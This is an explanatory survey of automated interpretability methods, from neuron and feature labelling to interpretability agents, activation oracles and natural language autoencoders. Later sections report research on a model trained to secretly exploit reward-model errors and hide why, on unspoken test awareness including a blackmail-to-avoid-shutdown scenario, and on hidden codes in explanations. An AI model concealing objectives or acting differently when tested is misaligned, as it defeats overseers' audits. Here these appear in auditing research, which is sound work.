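The second description is too broad and the third too narrow, but their scores are almost the same. The scores also depend on the test text. If researchers use only texts that strongly activate the feature, nearly every "stop" in them will follow "don't" or "won't". If 1,000 tokens contained ten of those and one other "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" would score 0.95. GPT-4 is also likely to write descriptions that are too broad, because the 20 texts it reads contain few counterexamples.

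### Why most neurons scored poorly

Most of the descriptions were poor. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 1 in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in one layer, even on a mix of strongly activating and random texts. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

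A low score can have several causes, which can't be told apart from the score alone. The description may be bad, the simulator may have applied a good description badly, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things and have no short description. The team found some evidence for all three. People were better than GPT-4 at both describing and simulating neurons, and many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

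Even the best scores were not very reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the top-scoring 0.6% of neuron descriptions on new texts. Neurons were active for 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its description.

Bills and colleagues searched for directions among a layer's activations to see whether these would be easier to describe than neurons. They alternated between asking GPT-4 to describe a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. But the search selected directions for being easy to describe, so the high score is not evidence that the network uses them.

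### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers now mostly label features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and there can be far more features than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a large model could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features. Simulation takes a lot of compute at that scale, because the simulator has to predict each feature's activation on every token.

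Tests that need less compute treat the label as a classifier. In detection, a language model is given the label and an excerpt and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some words in the excerpt are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those words. Both tests include excerpts in which the feature is inactive, so a label that is too broad scores lower on precision. A third test, surprisal, checks whether a language model predicts texts that activate the feature better when it is given the label.

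These tests make it practical to score many labels, but the labels can be vague. Atkinson and Feucht mention a proposal from the 2023 audit to write explanations in a programming language instead, because a program's meaning is exact.

### Describing when a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) did this for individual weights. They studied small language models trained so that about 98% or 99% of the weights were zero, to find out whether the remaining weights have simple roles. For comparison, they tested two dense models, which have no such constraint.

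They first set one weight to zero and recorded how much the model's prediction changed at each position in a large collection of text. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the passages with the largest changes and wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function checks the tokens around a position and returns "true" if the weight should matter there.

To test a function f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where f is true, and measured how much of the damage this avoided:

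recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where f is true − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − original loss)

They calculated the "inverse" in the same way, but kept the weight only where f is false. A good function has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so its score is

score = the lower of recovery and (1 − inverse)

For example, removing one weight from a model of Python code raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Gemini's function was true on the words "import" and "from". Keeping the weight only at those words undid the entire increase, and keeping it everywhere else undid none of it, so the function scored 1. A function that is true everywhere would also score 1, so the researchers accepted only functions true at no more than half of all positions.

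A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the function | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

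The last column shows why repeated testing matters. Almost none of the simple roles found for weights in the dense models hold up reliably, even though a fair number of weights seem to have them on the original text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed.

The percentages depend on the labeller as well as the weights. When the researchers replaced Gemini with other language models, the percentages changed by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Weights can also fail because the functions examine only nearby tokens. For example, a weight that matters whenever the text refers to a person would probably fail, even if its role is simple.

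Labels for weights can be more specific than labels for neurons. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and a labeller given only its activations might describe it no more precisely than that. Its nine nonzero input weights have separate roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### When a part is active and what it does

Neither the neuron descriptions nor the Python functions explain what a part does once it is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be making the model start the next word with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score 1 in both cases.

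To tell these apart, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and observe the effect. If the neuron prepares for a capital letter, raising its activation in the middle of a sentence should make capitalised words more likely. If it counts sentences, raising its activation should affect something else, perhaps when the model ends a paragraph.

Bills and colleagues did propose a score that uses such a change:

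ablation score = 1 − (change in output when simulated activations replace the real ones) / (change in output when the neuron's average activation replaces them)

The ablation score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. It measures only whether a description predicts activations well enough to preserve the model's predictions. A perfect description of when the full-stop neuron is active would score 1 even if the neuron's purpose remained unknown. The team mostly used the correlation because the ablation score takes a lot of computation and the two usually agree.

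The Python function for the weight that matters on "import" and "from" likewise shows where removing the weight does harm, but not which next words the weight makes more likely. In the 2023 audit, changing the neurons' activations produced little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggest.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

A language model that sees only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly cannot check its first guess about what the neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's descriptions scored higher when they asked it for possible counterexamples and let it revise each description after seeing how the neuron responded. In 2024, researchers at MIT went further with MAIA, a system that lets a language model choose its own tests.

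MAIA studies the parts of vision models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the researcher asks a question, such as what a neuron responds to, and GPT-4V writes short programs that call a set of tools. The tools can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text description, edit existing images, and measure the neuron's response to any of them. For example, if the retrieved images all show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate images of a dog on a sofa and a lawn without a dog, measure the neuron's response to each, and use the results to plan the next experiment.

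The team tested how well MAIA's descriptions predicted a neuron's activation. Given a description, a language model chose from a mixed pool the seven image prompts that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. If the description is good, the neuron's actual activation differs greatly between the two sets. For artificial neurons with a known correct description, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools.

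A more practical test used pictures of dogs whose backgrounds could mislead a classifier. MAIA selected neurons that responded to one breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on the test images than one that used all the neurons.

Later agents keep much of this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the agent write code more freely and reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label the visual concepts of another system. This version is instructed to run small experiments, with one to three images each, and must answer after 25 rounds.

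### One cycle of hypothesis, test and revision

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces a system called InterpAgent. One of its agents finds features in language models, and another explains them.

A user can ask for features related to Spanish, for example, without knowing where to look. The first agent writes prompts in Spanish and in other languages, and records how strongly every feature responds to each prompt. It then tests whether each feature responds differently to the Spanish prompts, corrects for the number of tests, and drops differences that are statistically significant but small. A language model screens the remaining candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

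The second agent starts with a first label and repeats a cycle:

1. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar texts that should not.
2. It runs all 24 through the model and records the feature's activations.
3. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference between the two sets of texts.
4. It looks at the measures on which the label did worst and proposes a revision.

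For one feature, the first label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology. The agent found that informal French was what mattered most. The system ranked all five labels on each measure and averaged the ranks:

| Label | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| First label: knowledge and understanding, about technology and troubleshooting | 4.07 |
| Revision 1: informal French phrasing, in technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.28 |
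| Revision 2: informal French syntax and colloquial expressions, in technical troubleshooting | 1.92 |
| Revision 3: informal colloquial French phrases, in troubleshooting technology | 3.50 |
| Revision 4: colloquial French expressions and syntax, in informal technical troubleshooting | 3.21 |

The first revision corrected an omission. The last three mean almost the same thing, but their ranks range from 1.92 to 3.50, so the ranking seems quite noisy. All four revisions still mention troubleshooting. Informal French about cooking would be a good test of whether that part is needed.

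Sometimes the cycle does not produce a single answer. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" ranked almost equally, and the agent reported that the feature probably has more than one meaning.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the first one for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79.2% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each first label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time, so the win rates alone are weak evidence that revising helps. It probably does help, because most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, when there were fewer revisions to rank against the first label.

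### Comparing an agent with published research

Researchers can avoid relying on an agent's own tests by giving it a problem that experts have already solved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published circuits and found that agreement with the experts can be misleading.

The best-known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Experts had sorted the heads into groups by function, such as detecting a repeated name or copying the right name to the end.

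Haklay and colleagues gave each component to an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The agent could see which earlier words a head attends to and which next words the model under study favours at an intermediate layer. It could also replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence and see how the prediction changed. In each round, it examined the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and a second language model, GPT-5, matched those descriptions to the experts'.

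The agent's answers often agreed with the experts', but so did those of a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. Being able to choose experiments made no consistent difference to the score.

#### Experts can be wrong or incomplete

The published descriptions are not always reliable for grading an agent's answers. Experts had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent did not consistently see this, so Haklay's team checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more regularly on the sentences the experts studied, but an agent that reported the irregularity would still be marked down.

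Other researchers avoid this problem by planting an objective in a model, so that they already know the right answer when agents audit it.

#### Agents can remember the answer

Claude had learned some of the answers in training. When the team asked it about the circuit for Mary and John without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and what each one does. This prior knowledge was easy to miss because, during its analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, rarely used the published terms, and still made mistakes. On a different task, tracking which object is in which box, it did not report knowing the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm.

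To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude had answered only from memory, noise would hardly have affected its accuracy. Its accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 but fell sharply above that, so Claude did use the experiments, at least in part. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

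#### A matching answer can hide a poor method

A score based on the final answer doesn't measure how carefully a system tested that answer. The agent checked whether a head that seemed to track who receives a drink also worked in sentences about talking, sentences about companies instead of people, and sentences in which both people act. The single-pass system could not run any of these tests, but it received about the same score. Even if both systems give the same correct answer, the agent deserves more trust on a new circuit, where nobody knows the correct answer, because it tried to disprove its own explanation.

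### Swapping parts that should be interchangeable

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output.

An attention head has two sets of weights. One determines which words the head attends to (KQ), and the other determines what it copies from them (OV). The team replaced one head's KQ weights with another's, did the same separately for the OV weights, and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

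distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero if they are identical.

To judge a grouping, the team then calculated a silhouette score for each head. Let a be its average distance from the other heads in its own group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group:

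silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a head is 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group, it scores 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In the wrong group, the same head would score −0.75. The table gives average scores for the five circuits the team tested this way.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with the right name (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
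| Completing with the right name (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Naming the colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups generally scored best, which suggests the test measures something real. Both AI systems did better than random grouping, but their average scores were mostly near zero. Scores varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, higher than the experts' 0.16, so a researcher could run the agent several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

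The descriptions can be wrong even when the score is high. If an agent correctly grouped all the heads that copy the right name but described them as copying the wrong one, the silhouette would not change. A correct grouping can also score low, because two heads in different layers may do the same job on information that the network stores differently, and swapping them would then cause damage. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

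### Reading and editing raw weights

Some researchers train models to read activations directly. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, instead gave a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, the weights of other networks. In one test, Astra had no tools and received only the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple computer game. It named the right game for all four networks tested, including one that plays Breakout, in which a paddle hits a ball at bricks.

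The task was easier than it sounds because Astra knew which inputs stood for the player, moving objects and obstacles, and which square of the game board each one came from. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to plot how strongly the first layer's weights respond to each square. In the Breakout plot, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from such plots. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model. By the time he wrote, it had finished three games and identified all of them, taking 46 to 65 minutes each.

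Reading weights without tools has worked only for tiny networks. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that these had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights, and that Astra used Python in every experiment on a language model. Astra failed all four times it had to tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to flattering users. Once it could also see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it chose correctly for all three pairs, but guessing would do that one time in eight.

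Edits provide stronger evidence than names because they test a claim about what the weights do. One of the small networks controlled a car that had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and the car had failed in all 256 attempts. Given the weights and a recording of one failure, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

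One of the models Astra edited was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of texts, one with a repetitive loop and one without, compared the model's activations on them, and traced the loops to one direction in the output of two layers. It removed that direction by changing 0.016% of the weights. The share of maths problems the model solved rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

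The fall in overlong answers supports Astra's explanation, since it is what should happen if that direction contributes to the loops. Maier notes that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Goedecke points out that human researchers already find and remove directions in much the same way. The outcome also varied with how many times Astra could run Qwen on practice problems. The 48.1% result came with 50 runs, while an attempt with 25 reached only 14.1%, but Takehi's team tried each number only once.

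## Translating internal activity into sentences

Some researchers train a language model specifically to turn activations into words, instead of asking a general-purpose model such as Astra to interpret a network. People could then read what a model represents at a given point in a text without labelling features or tracing circuits. These descriptions are hard to check because a language model can write a plausible sentence about an activation even if it is false.

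### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four language models, each starting from a copy of the model it would study. A question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software scales an activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h and adds the two:

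new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle learns from about a million examples for which the researchers already know the answer:

- questions about the instructions that the model under study was following, such as what tone it had to use
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

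Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on twenty versions of one model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle, which had not been trained on activations from these versions, named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn. Researchers can check whether a review is positive, but they have no verified explanation of why a model changed its answer halfway through a problem. Oracles also aren't trained to express doubt, so they often present guesses as answers.

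In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make the oracles' answers more specific and less often invented. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. Training on these questions helped more than any of their other changes, but the improved oracles still often invent details.

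A simple precaution is to ask the same question several times. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an answer that met this threshold.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that does not need known answers, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It relies on the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild the activation. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

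- The verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces AR(z), its estimate of the original activation.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two lists of numbers:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the team reports the share of variance explained:

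share = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.2, the share is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%.

Two plain copies of the model cannot do this at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with a summarisation task. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

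Reinforcement learning then improved the pair. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation with lower error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The share of variance explained rose to 60–80%.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, they turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The final method also penalises the verbalizer for writing too differently from how it did initially. To check whether the descriptions contained hidden codes, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the descriptions mean.

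Reading activations this way is slow. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

### Replies in Russian and a planned rhyme

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker. These references appeared before the message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four more conversations, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model used it.

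This pattern made the team suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. It is hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led to the same idea, unless the researchers already suspected that the model had guessed the user's native language.

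Another experiment tested whether editing a description would change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

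Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the change may only make the model more likely to say it. A second edit avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference, odd answers became more common. "Penalty" does not name the answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile, and the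 team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs of unspoken test awareness

Developers test models in invented scenarios, for example by giving a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. A model's output sometimes mentions that the scenario may be a test, but a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

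Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of at least one token clearly referred to a test. The share of transcripts showing awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on a standard coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

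The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with 50 real coding sessions, two of which (4%) counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness by itself. A transcript also counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, which magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

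The changes between conditions are more convincing than the rates. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the awareness. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested.

The method can also miss awareness that is certainly there. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the model's answers more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion often didn't mention it.

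### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They trained it on fake documents about an Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

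Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. The table combines their results with the win rates Anthropic reports.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 3% | 12–15% |
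| The first stage, including the fake documents | search alone did well | no benefit |
| All stages | worse than with the first stage only | better than without an NLA |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects them. The agent did worse with more training data because it mostly searched the later stages, where it expected to find the cause.

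An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is a weak safeguard, but the improvement without any training data is large. The improvement also depended on choosing the right layer. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

### Confabulated details

When the verbalizer described the couplet about the carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. This is a confabulation, a specific statement in an AI-written explanation that has no basis in the activation or the input.

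Confabulations about the input are easy to catch because anyone can compare them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to learn which kinds of claims are more reliable. Claims about a text's theme, such as Korean dynastic history, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for repeated themes and checks important findings with other methods.

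*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still very informative, because another language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

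Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek's team retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so their results may not actually conflict. Training did not make the descriptions more accurate in either study.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests why the loss does so little to discourage false details. The study replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one released NLA's descriptions with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly got worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the pattern fits the other results. The activation seems to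 contain the gist of the text and few of its details, so inventing the rest barely increases the verbalizer's loss.

### The activation or the translator's own knowledge

Suppose someone runs a model on the words "United States" and asks a translator which currency the activation relates to. If the translator outputs "dollar", it may have decoded the currency from the activation, or it may have decoded the country and added the currency from what it learned in training.

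In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens. Privileged information here means facts about a model's internal state that nobody could get from its input or by prompting it. They studied methods older than NLAs, including a translator trained to answer questions. On six standard tasks like the currency question, this translator averaged 64% for one language model and 61% for another. The same two models scored 64% and 68% when given the original text instead of activations, so we cannot tell from these tasks whether a translator reads anything privileged.

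They then used facts that only one of the two models had been trained on. First, they trained the model under study on facts about invented people with invented nationalities and favourite foods. The translators, which had not been trained on these facts, got every question wrong. Next, they trained only the translator on the facts. The internal activity of the model under study now contained none of them, but the translator still gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain part of this. The rest must come from the translator's own training.

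Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test and got a better result. They taught models facts about 100 fictional people, with the attributes shuffled so that a name gave no clue to someone's favourite food. Their oracles had never learned the facts and received only activations from the sentence that introduced each person by name. For the three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained translator. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. More varied training evidently lets an oracle read some privileged information, though it is still wrong most of the time.

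NLAs have passed similar tests with secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained NLAs on four ordinary models and applied them, unchanged, to versions that had learned to conceal a word. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between the altered model's activation and the original's, which revealed the word for most of the altered models. In both studies, the verbalizer had not learned the secret during training.

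The audit of the planted objective lacks this safeguard. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had also learned about the fake Oxford study. When a description mentions the study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Either source is useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but this ambiguity makes the description weaker evidence that the model was using the knowledge while it wrote a recipe.

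### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description may misstate what an activation does even if all its information comes from that activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that gives both the words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and the activation's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The trigger words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. If so, someone could delete the stated purpose or replace it with a false one, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The score therefore measures whether the text is sufficient to identify the activation, without testing whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

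In the rhyme experiment, editing the description changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld don't think this answers their objection, because the evidence comes from the intervention and not from the reconstruction score. They are right, but that is a reason to run more such interventions, which an NLA makes easy to set up. Their objection is stronger when there is nothing to compare a description with. For example, the experiments on test awareness show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state could be a belief about being tested, or it could only register that a prompt looks artificial.

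Dingeto found cases in which false wording helped the reconstruction. He trained small NLAs on stories generated from a template, so he knew every fact an activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which a wrong word consistently conveyed something about the activation. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the wrong words mostly stopped helping, but true words still helped. Paraphrasing might not reveal such a code, because a paraphrase can keep the wrong word or replace it with a synonym.

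People who need to judge a model's behaviour may still find an NLA more useful than an oracle. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI monitors had to pick out the true account of what a model was doing. They did somewhat better with an NLA's description than with an oracle's answer to one general question, except on a task about whether the model had followed a hint.

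### Changing what the reconstruction rewards

Lek and colleagues identified a flaw in the NLA's loss and tried to repair it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, so it is informative. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. With no description at all, the average error is also 2. More generally, the best possible average error for activations of length 1 is

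2 − 2 × (length of the average of the activations that fit the description)

The two horizontal activations cancel out, so their average has length 0, and the verbalizer gets no reward for being informative.

Flow-NLA is an alternative in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise, much as a diffusion model does with images. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify "right" as the correct one. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise over a range of noise levels.

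| Model and training method | Unsupported claims | Accuracy of classification from the description | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary NLA | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary NLA | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary NLA | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
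| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as informative on this measure and became better written, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in confabulation that Lek's team saw during ordinary training. The new reward still depends only on how well a description helps to rebuild the activation, so training can still reward false claims that help.

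### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto's repair, decodability supervision, changes the model under study and not its translator. During training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors become part of the loss:

loss = ordinary language-model loss + w × error of the predictors

The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. In the artificial stories, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's ordinary loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

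The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a record of whether each had appeared recently. New classifiers could detect this from the activations with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the extra training. The verbalizer improved much less. When it stated that a word had appeared, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% before.

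Dingeto proposes using a classifier to check the verbalizer's claims. On Pythia, the classifier scored true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training. He also tested an adversary that inserts false words into a description while keeping the reconstruction score high. The classifier still detected these false words with an AUC of 0.952, but without the extra training it did no better than guessing.

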